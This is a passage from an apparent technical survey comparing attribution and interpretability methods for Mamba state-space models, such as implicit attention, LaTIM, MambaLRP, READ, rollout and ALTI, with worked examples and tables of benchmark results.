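| Weight in α | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.4 | |
| Contribution by position, from α | 1.8 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Weight in H | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.55 | |
| Contribution by token, from H | 0.9 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 1.2 |

Both sums are exact, but the contributions of tokens 2 and 3 have changed sign. Token 2 now raises the output because the convolution carried half of it into position 3, where the recurrence gave it a large positive weight.

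Wolf and colleagues leave the linear projections out of H because these act on each token separately, and they also ignore the constant bias terms. But the projections mix channels, so without them there is still one H per channel, and the problem of adding up these matrices remains. The Mamba-2 formula needs another diagonal matrix in front, for a normalisation step after the gate. Griffin has no activation between its convolution and its recurrence, so its formula has no Z. The RWKV version leaves out the mixing of neighbouring tokens in the values.

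### Whether the diagonals explain the nonlinearities

Any function that gives zero for an input of zero can be written as a coefficient times its input, if the coefficient may depend on that input. For example, x³ is x² times x. Z turns SiLU into a multiplication in the same way, so the exactness of H is no evidence of how SiLU behaves when its input changes.

At an input of −1.28, the sigmoid is 0.22, so H uses a factor of 0.22 for SiLU. But SiLU is at its minimum there, so its true slope is zero and a small change in the input has almost no effect on the output. At an input of 2.2, H uses a factor of 0.90, while the true slope is 1.10. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) describes the Mamba layer as linear "along each realized trajectory", meaning for one particular run. H extends this kind of description to the rest of the block, so it also applies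 only to one particular run.

The three added matrices differ in how much they explain. M contains learned constants, so it explains what the convolution does to any input. Z mostly just rewrites a nonlinearity as a matrix, but it apparently matters little. When Wolf and colleagues left Z out of their attribution map for images, the map's overlap with the outlines of objects fell only from 62.5% to 62.4%, far less than when they left out the convolution or the gate.

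The gate term, W′, is difficult because the gate clearly matters, but H includes it only as a multiplier. H therefore attributes the output entirely to the tokens that the recurrence combined, without counting the current token's role in setting the gate.

### LaTIM's approximation and its exact variant

SiLU acts on a mixture of tokens, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. LaTIM nevertheless splits the mixture into its parts and applies SiLU to each part separately. In the example, the mixture at position 3 is 1.28, made up of 2.8 from token 2 and −1.5 from token 3, and SiLU turns it into 1.0:

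| How to divide the value 1.0 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the parts, as in H | 2.2 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| SiLU of each part, as in LaTIM | 2.7 | −0.3 | 2.4 |

LaTIM's version is far off here because the two parts have opposite signs, and SiLU shrinks the negative one to almost zero when applied to it alone. When both parts are positive, the error is much smaller. Pitorro and Treviso also tried replacing SiLU with simple polynomials, but these reproduced the layers' outputs less well.

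LaTIM's contribution vectors include the gate and the output projection, so they cover all the channels at once. This solves the problem of how to add up the channels, which H does not solve.

The copying test, where LaTIM did much better than α in Mamba-2, made some allowance for the convolution by also counting the positions next to the true source as correct. Pitorro and Treviso noticed that their models read from slightly shifted positions, so an exact match between source and copy would have been the wrong standard.

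They also fine-tuned Mamba models to translate and compared the maps with reference alignments, which record which words translate which. The alignment error rate is 0 for a perfect match. These are the results for German to English:

| Method | Mamba, 130M | Mamba, 370M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 370M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention, best layer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LaTIM with vector norms, best layer | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
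| MambaLRP, whole model | 0.50 | 0.47 | not defined | not defined |

LaTIM nearly halves the error of the α maps. Its lead over MambaLRP is harder to judge, since LaTIM's score comes from its best layer while MambaLRP's covers the whole model, and LaTIM did worse when it combined layers. Alignment is also a test of plausibility, since a model can translate a word correctly using information from neighbouring words, and a faithful map would then differ from the reference.

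Pitorro and Treviso also eliminated the approximation. They continued training a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model while gradually removing the SiLU activation, which made the split between tokens exact. The average error, which in the original model grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third, fell to zero. Translation quality hardly changed, at 83.3 against 83.4 on the COMET scale.

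The exact variant had an alignment error rate of 0.46, compared with 0.47 for the original. But a model that had the same extra training and kept SiLU also scored 0.46, so removing the approximation didn't improve the maps by this measure. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to use LaTIM on an ordinary Mamba. It also shows that zero decomposition error guarantees little, because the parts now add up to the output but the sum still treats Δ, B, C and the gate as fixed, when they depend on the tokens. H has no error from SiLU either, and needs no retraining.

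### Counting the gate once

Gradient × Input, the method that MambaLRP corrects, has the opposite problem with the gate. If we hold the selection parameters and the sigmoids constant, the recurrence's output and the gate are both proportional to the block's input. Their product grows with the square of the input, so its derivative times the input is twice the product itself. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prove this for Mamba's gate and call it a "spurious doubling of relevance". If relevance passed through ten gates in succession, the total would grow about a thousandfold.

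MambaLRP splits relevance equally between the recurrence and the gate. It does this by computing the gradient as if half of their product were a constant. The gate's half ends up at the current position because the gate depends only on the current token.

Take the third output of the example again, without the convolution, and give it a gate of 0.5. The recurrence's output of 1.2 becomes 0.6, which we can divide in several ways:

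| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the gate fixed (H, LaTIM, READ) | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Hold the recurrence's output fixed | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Split equally (MambaLRP) | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Count both in full (Gradient × Input) | 0.9 | −1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The second row is as exact as the first, but it assigns all the credit to the current token in every row of the matrix, whatever the recurrence did. Exactness therefore does not determine which factor of a product to treat as the content and which as the coefficient.

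Faithfulness tests give some evidence. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared three of the rules with their perturbation test, in which higher scores are better:

| Treatment of the gate | Film reviews, Mamba-130M | ImageNet, Vision Mamba | Conserves relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally | 1.978 | 4.715 | yes |
| Count both in full | 1.721 | 4.022 | no |
| Hold the gate fixed | 1.577 | 3.592 | yes |

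Holding the gate fixed did worst, even though it conserves relevance and counting both in full does not, so conservation can't explain why the equal split works better. The two better rules both send some relevance through the gate, which suggests that maps lose something when they treat the gate only as a multiplier. The equal split is a convention, and these results don't show that one half is the right share.

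MambaLRP's rule for SiLU is the same factorisation as Z. It treats the sigmoid as constant and passes relevance through unchanged, whereas Gradient × Input would turn the value of 1.0 at position 3 into a score of 1.28. Dropping this rule lowered the two scores only to 1.943 and 4.618, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that SiLU matters much less than the gate.

### Swapping gates between videos

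Since READ holds the gate fixed, Trędowicz and colleagues tested how much of a prediction the gate determines. They ran one clip, B, through VideoMamba and replaced some of the model's internal quantities with those from another clip, A. They could replace the step size Δ, the parameters B and C, the gate, or any combination. If the gate decides the prediction, replacing it should make the model predict clip A's class even though it is processing clip B's content.

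They used 40 pairs each from Something-Something V2 and Kinetics-400, and the table gives the results in that order. The correlations compare the scores for all classes with those of each original clip.

| Taken from clip A | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Predicts A's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, Δ, B and C | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.11 / 0.06 | 92% / 92% |
| Gate and Δ | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.12 / 0.06 | 92% / 98% |
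| Gate only | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.12 / 0.07 | 88% / 92% |
| Δ, B and C | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 2% / 0% |
| Δ only | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 2% / 0% |
| B and C | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0% / 0% |
| Nothing | 0.10 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 2% / 2% |

To check the code, they also replaced all the quantities with those from the same clip, and this reproduced the original scores almost perfectly.

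The gate alone carries over A's class in 88% of the 40 pairs, while the selection parameters do so in only 2%. The sample is small, so the gate's true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a difference this large.

Selection is still important. Replacing clip B's Δ, B and C with clip A's lowers the correlation with clip B's own scores from 1.00 to 0.26 and 0.32, so the model no longer recognises clip B properly either. The step size Δ accounts for most of the drop, since replacing it alone does nearly as much harm, while replacing only B and C leaves a correlation of about 0.76. A plausible explanation is that the step sizes control when the layer writes and forgets, so step sizes suited to clip A would keep the wrong parts of clip B without adding anything about clip A.

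Trędowicz and colleagues note that the gate, which seems to settle the class, does not mix information along the sequence. That is true within a single block, but the gates in later blocks depend on vectors into which earlier scans have already mixed information from the whole clip. A's gates can therefore bring in A's class even if A's scans recognised it. The swap shows where the class information is when the gate acts, but not which component extracted it from the video.

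They take the result as support for READ, because the method includes the gate as a fixed scaling and so keeps the part that carries the class. The result also exposes a weakness, which is that READ doesn't count a patch's effect on the gates. If we applied READ to a mixed run with B's content and A's gates, the sum within each block would still be exact, and the map would divide the score for A's class among the patches of clip B. Yet the model chose that class because of gates that came from a different video. In an ordinary run, the gates and the content come from the same clip, so the map is more likely to point to the right places, but it still leaves out each patch's effect on the gates.

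The experiment covers only VideoMamba, and its result may not extend to other models, such as the language model Mamba-2.8b. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied how that model completes facts such as the sport Michael Jordan played. They replaced Jordan with Pelé in the prompt, then restored internal values from the original run at one position and ten neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring the gate had very weak effects, while restoring the recurrence's output had strong effects in the later layers at the last token of the prompt.

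The gate was still necessary in the language model. When Sharma and colleagues restored the full vector at the subject's last token but blocked its path through the gate, much of the recovery disappeared in roughly the first 27 layers. Blocking the path through the convolution and recurrence reduced the recovery less. The two studies differ in task and in how much they replaced at once, so they don't contradict each other. But while the gate alone seems to carry the answer in VideoMamba, the language model results provide no evidence that it does so there.

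## Whether maps from successive layers can be multiplied together

Most of the maps described so far cover one block, but a Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 blocks. To find out which words led to a prediction, researchers have to connect the maps of successive blocks. The best-known method, which comes from work on transformers, is to multiply the maps together as matrices.

### Rollout and flow in transformers

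Positions in deep layers mix information from several words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) therefore trace attention weights back to the input by treating them as a graph. Each position in each layer is a point, and the attention weights are the strengths of the links between one layer and the next.

Attention rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes along a link between two positions in successive layers. A path's strength is the product of the weights along it, and the total from an input token to an output is the sum of the strengths of all paths between them. If position 3 gives position 2 a weight of 0.4 in the second layer, and position 2 gives token 1 a weight of 0.5 in the first, that path has a strength of 0.2. Multiplying the layers' matrices computes all of these sums at once.

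The residual connection also carries each position's vector past the attention layer. Abnar and Zuidema account for this by averaging the attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

The rollout for L layers is then A_L … A_2 A_1.

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. The path in the example could carry 0.4, the smallest capacity among its links. An algorithm finds the maximum flow between an output and an input token along all paths together. This is much slower, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

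Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. In the first layer, where positions still hold mostly their own words, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, they compared the maps with gradients instead and found almost no relation for any method, with last-layer correlations of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

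They also warn that both methods favour early tokens in models that process text in one direction, since early tokens have more paths to the output. Mamba language models also process text this way. Their decays work against the bias by weakening the influence of distant tokens, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

### Rollout for Mamba

Ali and colleagues adapted rollout to Mamba in three steps. They average each layer's implicit attention matrices over the channels, add the identity matrix, and multiply the results over the layers:

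(I + ᾱ_L) … (I + ᾱ_2)(I + ᾱ_1)

where ᾱ is a layer's average matrix. If a model scans in both directions, they first add the two directions' matrices. In an image classifier, the class token's row of the product becomes the map.

These maps did about as well as a vision transformer's in the paper's perturbation tests. But the method assumes that one average matrix can represent every channel and that positive and negative weights can be averaged. It also assumes that a fixed identity matrix gives the residual its proper weight and that the block's other operations at individual positions don't matter.

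### Averaging over channels

Suppose a token has a weight of +0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another, and a value of 4 in both. The layer adds 2 to the first channel and subtracts 2 from the second. The average weight is zero, so rollout shows no link, although the token affects both channels. If the next block uses the difference between the two channels, the token's effect there is 4. Taking absolute values before averaging would give a weight of 0.5, but that would be wrong if the next block added the channels, because the two effects would cancel.

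Averaging can also create a link where there is none. Suppose layer 1 moves content from token 1 to position 2 only in channel 1, and layer 2 moves content from position 2 to position 3 only in channel 2. If the channels never mix, nothing from token 1 reaches position 3, but the product of the averaged maps still shows a link between them.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
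| Layer 1: token 1 to position 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2: position 2 to position 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product of the two layers | 0 | 0 | 0.25 by rollout, 0 in fact |

Adding the identity doesn't change the 0.25, because neither layer links token 1 directly to position 3. When channels don't mix, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance between the two layers' weights across channels. Rollout leaves out this covariance, which is −0.25 here.

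Real Mamba blocks mix channels through their linear projections. If a projection fed channel 1 into channel 2 with a weight of −2, token 1's content would reach position 3 with a weight of −2. Rollout would still give 0.25, since it doesn't use the projections.

A transformer that estimates a person's pulse from video provides a partial parallel. Each position in this model can attend to only a limited number of others, but *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) reports that rollout put about 48% of its off-diagonal weight on excluded pairs. Some of these links may be genuine, because a token can reach an excluded position through a third. A corrected rollout raised the median share of the map that fell on skin from 0.57 to 0.68, with improvement in all 141 clips. However, plain rollout did about as well as raw attention on a faithfulness test, so the extra links mainly made the maps less plausible.

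### The residual connection and the projections

Rollout gives equal weight to a transformer's attention and its residual connection. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, criticise this and cite evidence that the residual connection has more influence in BERT.

In Mamba, the balance between the implicit weights and the residual depends on how large the implicit weights are. In the three-token example, counting the step size as part of the value changed token 2's weight from −0.4 to −4. The residual's weight is 1 in both cases, so rollout would give two different maps for the same computation.

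Trędowicz and colleagues measured how much VideoMamba's blocks add to the residual stream, the vector that the residual connections carry from block to block. The median shift is 23.8% of the vector's length, but the first block shifts it by 97%, so no fixed balance between the residual and the block's output can suit every block.

The projections matter as well. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) gives the example of two tokens that attend only to each other. After averaging with the identity, both rows of the matrix are ½ and ½, so rollout treats the two positions as identical. This is correct if the layer passes the tokens' vectors, x_1 and x_2, on unchanged. But if its projections reverse the vectors' signs, the outputs at the two positions are multiples of x_1 − x_2 and x_2 − x_1, which are opposites.

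Rollout can become uninformative in deep transformers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) studies how products of rollout matrices approach a matrix whose rows are all nearly the same. Suppose no two rows of any attention matrix differ by more than 0.5, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. After averaging with the identity, the maximum difference is 0.75 for each layer, and for the product of 24 layers it is at most 0.75²⁴, or about 0.001. Rollout would then produce almost the same map for every output position, even if the model's vectors at those positions were still very different.

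That result requires rows of positive numbers that sum to one, so it does not apply to Mamba, where the product can grow or shrink with each layer. If every row of every layer's matrix summed to 2.9, as the third row of the example does once we add the identity, the rows of the product would sum to about 10¹¹ after 24 layers. Scaling every row by the same factor would not change the ranking of tokens, but row sums differ between positions, so paths through positions with large weights gain weight relative to other paths at every layer.

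### When the product would be exact

*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026) presents a toy model in which rollout is exact. The model has a class token, two patches, two channels, and three layers with only attention and a residual connection. Both channels share the same matrices. The output is the sum of the class token's final values, 0.0955.

| | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Total |
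|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout weight (product of the three matrices) | 5.25 | 1.46 | 1.29 | |
| Sum of the token's input values | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | |
| Contribution to the output | 0 | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.0955 |

The contributions add up to the output (apart from rounding), but the rollout weights rank the tokens in the wrong order. The class token has the largest weight but contributes nothing, and patch 1 has a larger weight than patch 2 but contributes less. So even when the product of the maps is exact, the values are needed as well as the weights to work out how much each token contributes.

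Rollout would be exact in Mamba only if every channel used the same matrix, the residual had its true weight, the coefficients stayed frozen, and the block did nothing else to the vectors except multiply them all by the same constant. If the channels never mixed, they could use different matrices, because we could multiply each channel's matrices separately and combine the results at the end.

When channels mix, each link between two positions needs a separate weight for every pair of channels. For a 16-frame clip in a VideoMamba whose residual stream has 384 channels, that is about 1.5 trillion weights per layer. We don't have to store them, because with all the coefficients frozen, we can get the same sums by working backward from the output one block at a time and keeping the channels separate. The main problem with rollout is therefore that it averages the channels before multiplying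 the maps.

### Whether a position still represents its token

If position 5 still represented token 5 in every layer, we could add the maps instead of multiplying them. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether this holds in BERT. They trained a linear transformation to turn each hidden vector back into the vector of its input token, then picked the token in the same text whose vector was closest to the result. At the last of the 12 layers, this found the right token 93% of the time.

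They also measured how strongly each hidden vector responds to a small change in each input token. The original token at the vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The texts typically had 50 to 60 tokens, so an equal share would have been below 2%. In the last two layers, the original token was still the largest contributor at about 70% of positions.

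A hidden vector can therefore identify its original token even when most of its sensitivity is to other tokens. A map that attributes everything at position 5 to token 5 will be partly right but miss much of what other tokens contributed. Mamba may mix tokens to a different degree than BERT, because BERT reads in both directions and uses softmax attention.

Brunner and colleagues also found a problem for rollout. They prove that when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many attention matrices generally give the same output. For example, if two positions hold the same vector, shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change that layer's output. But it can change the rollout, because the two positions may have received their content from different tokens. A single Mamba channel has only one number per position, so two tokens are enough to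 cause the problem.

### READ's approximation across blocks

READ uses the simpler method of adding up the blocks' maps. This assumes that each position still represents its own patch and its near neighbours, and that later blocks pass on earlier results unchanged.

The shifts of 23.8% and 97% suggest that the second assumption could matter, but they don't measure the error directly, because they show how much each block adds and not how much of that addition depends on earlier blocks.

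Trędowicz and colleagues measured a related error at the end of the model. The final normalisation discards the length of the class token's vector, so the class score is not a simple sum of what the blocks added to that vector. A common shortcut takes the gradient at the final vector and uses it for every block. The resulting contributions add up to only 24–35% of the plain sum, which uses the classifier's own weights and reproduces the class score. This endpoint gradient assigns no contribution to changes along the final vector, even though the blocks together built that vector.

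READ instead averages the gradient along the path from the vector before each block to the vector after it. The blocks' contributions to the score then add up to the total change with a median relative error of less than one in a million, measured before READ divides the contributions among positions. This accounts for the final normalisation but does not change the approximation between blocks.

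Replacing the endpoint gradient with the averaged one also improved the maps only slightly. For ranking patches within frames, it raised the faithfulness score from 0.420 to 0.433 on Kinetics-400 and from 0.360 to 0.364 on Something-Something V2. Evidently, a map can rank patches fairly well even if its total is far off.

### ALTI and ALTI-Logit

ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper, keeps the multiplication but changes what goes into the matrices. It splits the attention block's output vector y_i into one vector T_ij for each input, taking in the projections, the residual connection and the normalisation. The score of input j is

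max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_ij‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. The method then rescales the scores so that each row sums to one.

For instance, suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (4, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which sum to the output (3, 1). Their scores before rescaling are 2, 1 and 0, so their shares are 67%, 33% and 0%. The third token gets no share because its vector points away from the output.

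The change made a large difference in BERT. The table gives the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the tokens that each method ranked highest, so a larger drop is better. GlobEnc also multiplies matrices, but it uses the lengths of the contribution vectors. Integrated gradients uses gradients and does not multiply maps.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | IMDb reviews | Verb agreement |
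|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Globenc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Much of rollout's weakness in these tests therefore came from using attention weights. But ALTI still reduces each vector to a single number before multiplying. It handles the +0.5 and −0.5 example because the channels stay separate within a layer. It can still fail on the other example. Suppose token 1 holds (1, 0) and tokens 2 and 3 both hold (0, 1). Layer 1 copies channel 1 from position 1 to position 2, which then holds (1, 1), half from each token. Layer 2 copies channel 2 from position 2 to position 3, which then holds (0, 2), half from position 2. Multiplying the shares gives token 1 a score of 0.25 at position 3, although none of token 1's content reached that position.

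ALTI also leaves out the transformer's feed-forward layers and the classifier, so its map is the same whichever class we ask about. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) addresses the second omission with ALTI-Logit. For each layer, this method calculates how much each position adds to the score of a particular next word, then uses the ALTI product up to that layer to divide that amount among the input tokens. In the paper's illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to the score of the word "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6.

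A simpler version of ALTI-Logit skips the product and assumes each position still represents its own token. The two methods agreed about equally well with the words that determine the right grammatical form, but ALTI-Logit did better when those words were far from the prediction. Tracking how tokens mix across layers seems to matter most over long distances. This test measures agreement with grammar, though, and a model might use other clues.

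LaTIM applies both ALTI and ALTI-Logit to Mamba. On the copying test, Pitorro and Treviso found that ALTI-Logit, which follows contributions to the final prediction, scored slightly below ALTI in the original Mamba (0.44 against 0.47) and in Mamba-2 (0.70 against 0.71). In Mamba-2, plain vector norms did better than either method.

### Gradients and relevance propagation

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) argue in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their method replaces each attention weight with a relevance score, multiplies this by a gradient for the chosen class, averages over the heads and keeps only positive results. It then adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does. The resulting maps are specific to a class but leave out evidence against it.

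Ali and colleagues changed the order of these steps when they adapted the method to Mamba. They average the implicit weights and the gradients over the channels separately, then multiply the two averages. In the example with weights of +0.5 and −0.5, suppose the gradients are +1 and −1. Both channels then support the class, and averaging the products gives 0.5. But the two separate averages are both 0, so their product is 0 and the link disappears from the map.

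In Cui and Fan's toy model, the entries of each layer's gradient-weighted matrix add up to 0.0955, the whole output. Each entry already includes every path from the input to the output through that link, so multiplying the three matrices counts the other layers' effects more than once. Cui and Fan add that gradient-weighted methods can miss an input that changes the prediction, because a gradient can be zero at the actual input even when a larger change would matter.

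Relevance propagation avoids averaging by passing the score backward through each channel and projection. In the second channel example, it correctly assigns token 1 zero relevance. But when large values cancel, the relevance scores can be much larger than the output. If the residual carries 10 and the block adds −9, the output is 1, and a proportional split assigns relevance of 10 and −9. Chefer and colleagues add a normalisation to limit such scores. In Mamba, the result also depends on MambaLRP's equal split of relevance at the gate.

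### Coefficients that change in higher layers

Keeping the channels separate still doesn't show what would happen if a token were different, because in stacked layers a token can alter the coefficients at later positions. In a model with 48 blocks, replacing the first word of a long text can change the coefficients at every position in all 47 blocks after the first.

Suppose that in one channel of the second block, the state after position 2 is 1, all of it from token 1. At position 3, the decay factor is 0.9, the layer adds nothing to the state and C is 1, so the output is 0.9. The vector at position 3 also contains information that the first block brought from token 2, and the second block uses this information to set the step size. Replacing token 2 raises the step size and lowers the decay factor to 0.1. The output falls to 0.1, although token 3 is unchanged and none of the state's content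 came from token 2.

A product of frozen maps assigns all of the 0.9 to token 1 and none to token 2, because it includes only paths that carry content. Token 2 instead changes one of the numbers in the product.

ALTI, READ and MambaLRP all hold these coefficients fixed. Gradient-weighted rollout can include some of the effect because its gradients pass through the selection parameters of later blocks. However, these gradients describe only very small changes.

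## Whether the matrix predicts the results of interventions

An account of causal information flow should predict what happens when someone intervenes. Researchers have intervened on Mamba models by replacing parts of the input, by deleting entries of the implicit attention matrix, and by resetting internal quantities such as the step size. These interventions answer different questions. The results already worked out for the three-token example, where the third output starts at 1.2, show how far the answers can differ:

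| Intervention on token 2 | Question it answers | New value of y_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the token with one that has a value of 0 and a step size of 2.3 | What would the output be for a different input? | 1.6 |
| Set the entry α_32 to zero | What would the output be without this token's term? | 3.2 |
| Raise the step size to 2.3 and keep the old value | What does this one quantity do, given all the others? | about −44 |

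We can predict the 3.2 from the matrix and the input values alone by subtracting token 2's contribution of −2.0 from the old output. To predict the other two results, we would also need to know what the new step size does.

### Replacing tokens and pixels

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a replacement test to compare MambaLRP with other methods, including two based on implicit attention. They fine-tuned Mamba language models of three sizes on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film-review sentences, identifying a medical occupation from a short biography, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and naming the emotion in a tweet. For images, they used a Vision Mamba trained on ImageNet.

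The table shows results from the perturbation test described earlier, which masked tokens or pixels in steps of 10% and tracked the model's score for the class it first predicted. Each value is the gap between the two orders of removal, for either the largest language model (2.8 billion parameters) or Vision Mamba. A larger gap is better, but the scale differs between columns.

| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | Sentence pairs | Tweets | ImageNet |
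|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.04 | −1.43 | 0.08 | −1.53 | −0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −1.91 | −0.75 | −4.23 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 4.31 | 1.22 |
| Attention rollout | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 2.43 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (MambaAttr) | 0.34 | 5.33 | 0.34 | 3.85 | 2.68 |
| Basic relevance propagation | 0.82 | 5.31 | 0.73 | 5.09 | 2.55 |
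| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 0.90 | 5.64 | 4.72 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. MambaAttr is the benchmark's name for the attribution maps of Ali and colleagues. Basic relevance propagation lacks the rules that MambaLRP adds for Mamba's components.

Rollout beat a random ranking in all 13 combinations of model and dataset. Ali and colleagues used gradient-weighted maps in all their language tests, but rollout uses no gradients, so its results show that the implicit attention matrices themselves contain some information about which words affect a Mamba model's answer. Rollout beat integrated gradients in 7 of the 13 combinations, and MambaAttr did so in 12.

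MambaLRP came first in all 13 comparisons, and rollout's score was only 9% to 57% of MambaLRP's. This counts against rollout's way of combining the implicit attention matrices more than against the matrices themselves, because inside the recurrence MambaLRP's scores are the matrix entries multiplied by their inputs. MambaLRP also keeps the channels separate and includes the gate and projections, while rollout averages the channels and leaves out the gate and projections.

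Implicit attention may also work better than the benchmark suggests. No code was available for applying the two attention methods to language models, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own and took the map from the last token's row. The comparison included only the matrix for the recurrence, not the whole-block matrix of Wolf and colleagues, which did much better in their image tests.

MambaLRP also ranked patches better than READ in the tests that Trędowicz and colleagues ran on the middle-sized VideoMamba. The tests included a control that favoured the centre of the frame without using the model. For ranking all the patches of Something-Something V2 clips, the control scored 0.100, while the two gradient-based methods scored 0.217 and 0.302. A map can therefore get part of its score on that dataset just by highlighting where the action usually is. The control scored only 0.053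 on Kinetics-400 and 0.006 on COIN.

The ranking reverses in the copying test that Pitorro and Treviso ran on the original Mamba. Implicit attention separated the true source tokens from the others with an area under the curve of 0.84, while MambaLRP reached only 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from random scores. This test measures whether a map locates the answer in the input, not whether changing the input there would change the prediction, so neither it nor an intervention test can replace the other.

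### What a replacement test can miss

The perturbation score depends only on the order in which a method ranks the inputs, so it penalizes maps surprisingly little for leaving out selection.

Take the earlier example of a token that only erases. Token 1 contributes 0.09 to the output, and token 2 contributes 0 but has erased most of token 1. A contribution map ranks token 1 first. Suppose we replace each token with a filler that writes nothing and erases little:

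| Order of replacement | Start | After one replacement | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (token 1, then token 2) | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Least relevant first (token 2, then token 1) | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 |

The second curve lies above the first, so the map gets a good score. But most of the gap comes from the rise to 0.81, which happens when we replace the token that the map leaves blank. MambaLIFT's map, with scores of 0.45 and −0.36, ranks the tokens in the same order and would get the same result, so the test can't distinguish a map that identifies the erasure from one that misses it.

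With hundreds of tokens, the two maps would usually rank some of them differently, so the test has more power in practice. But it still measures the combined effect of replacing groups of tokens, so a high score doesn't mean that a map predicts the effect of replacing any single token.

### The choice of replacement

If frozen maps omit something important, MambaLIFT, which assigns some credit to selection, should clearly outperform MambaLRP in a replacement test. Kakati and Puhan compared the two on 1,000 ImageNet images, separate from the 1,000 they used to tune the methods. They ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so strong evidence against a class also counted as relevant.

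| Method | VMamba, smaller model | VMamba, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients, average-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients, noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

When pixels were replaced with the average colour, MambaLIFT led MambaLRP by 0.28 on the smaller model (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35) and by 0.09 on the larger one (0.03 to 0.16).

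When Kakati and Puhan instead replaced the pixels with a blurred version of the image, the lead shrank. The interval was 0.003 to 0.118 for the smaller model and −0.029 to 0.087 for the larger one. They had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 0.10 as unimportant, so MambaLIFT counted as "non-inferior" on the smaller model, meaning that any disadvantage would be negligible, and "equivalent" on the larger one. Blurring removes detail but keeps the broad colours, so it changes the selection parameters by a different amount than the earlier replacement did.

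The tuning results add to the doubt about whether MambaLIFT's lead comes from selection. For ordinary image convolutions, both methods use an adjustable rule that strengthens contributions with the same sign as the output. On the smaller model, turning on this rule raised MambaLIFT's score from 2.79 to 4.10 and MambaLRP's from 1.89 to 3.85. Both gains are several times larger than the resulting lead of 0.25. The lead also depended on the reference image. With an image of one average colour, MambaLIFT's best score was 3.83, slightly below MambaLRP's best, and it scored higher than MambaLRP only when it averaged over four noise images.

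So a method that accounts for selection predicts the results of replacement about as well as one that freezes it, or slightly better. The selection path may add little to the ranking of pixels, or MambaLIFT may not credit it correctly, but we can't tell which from these scores.

### Why knockout is difficult in Mamba

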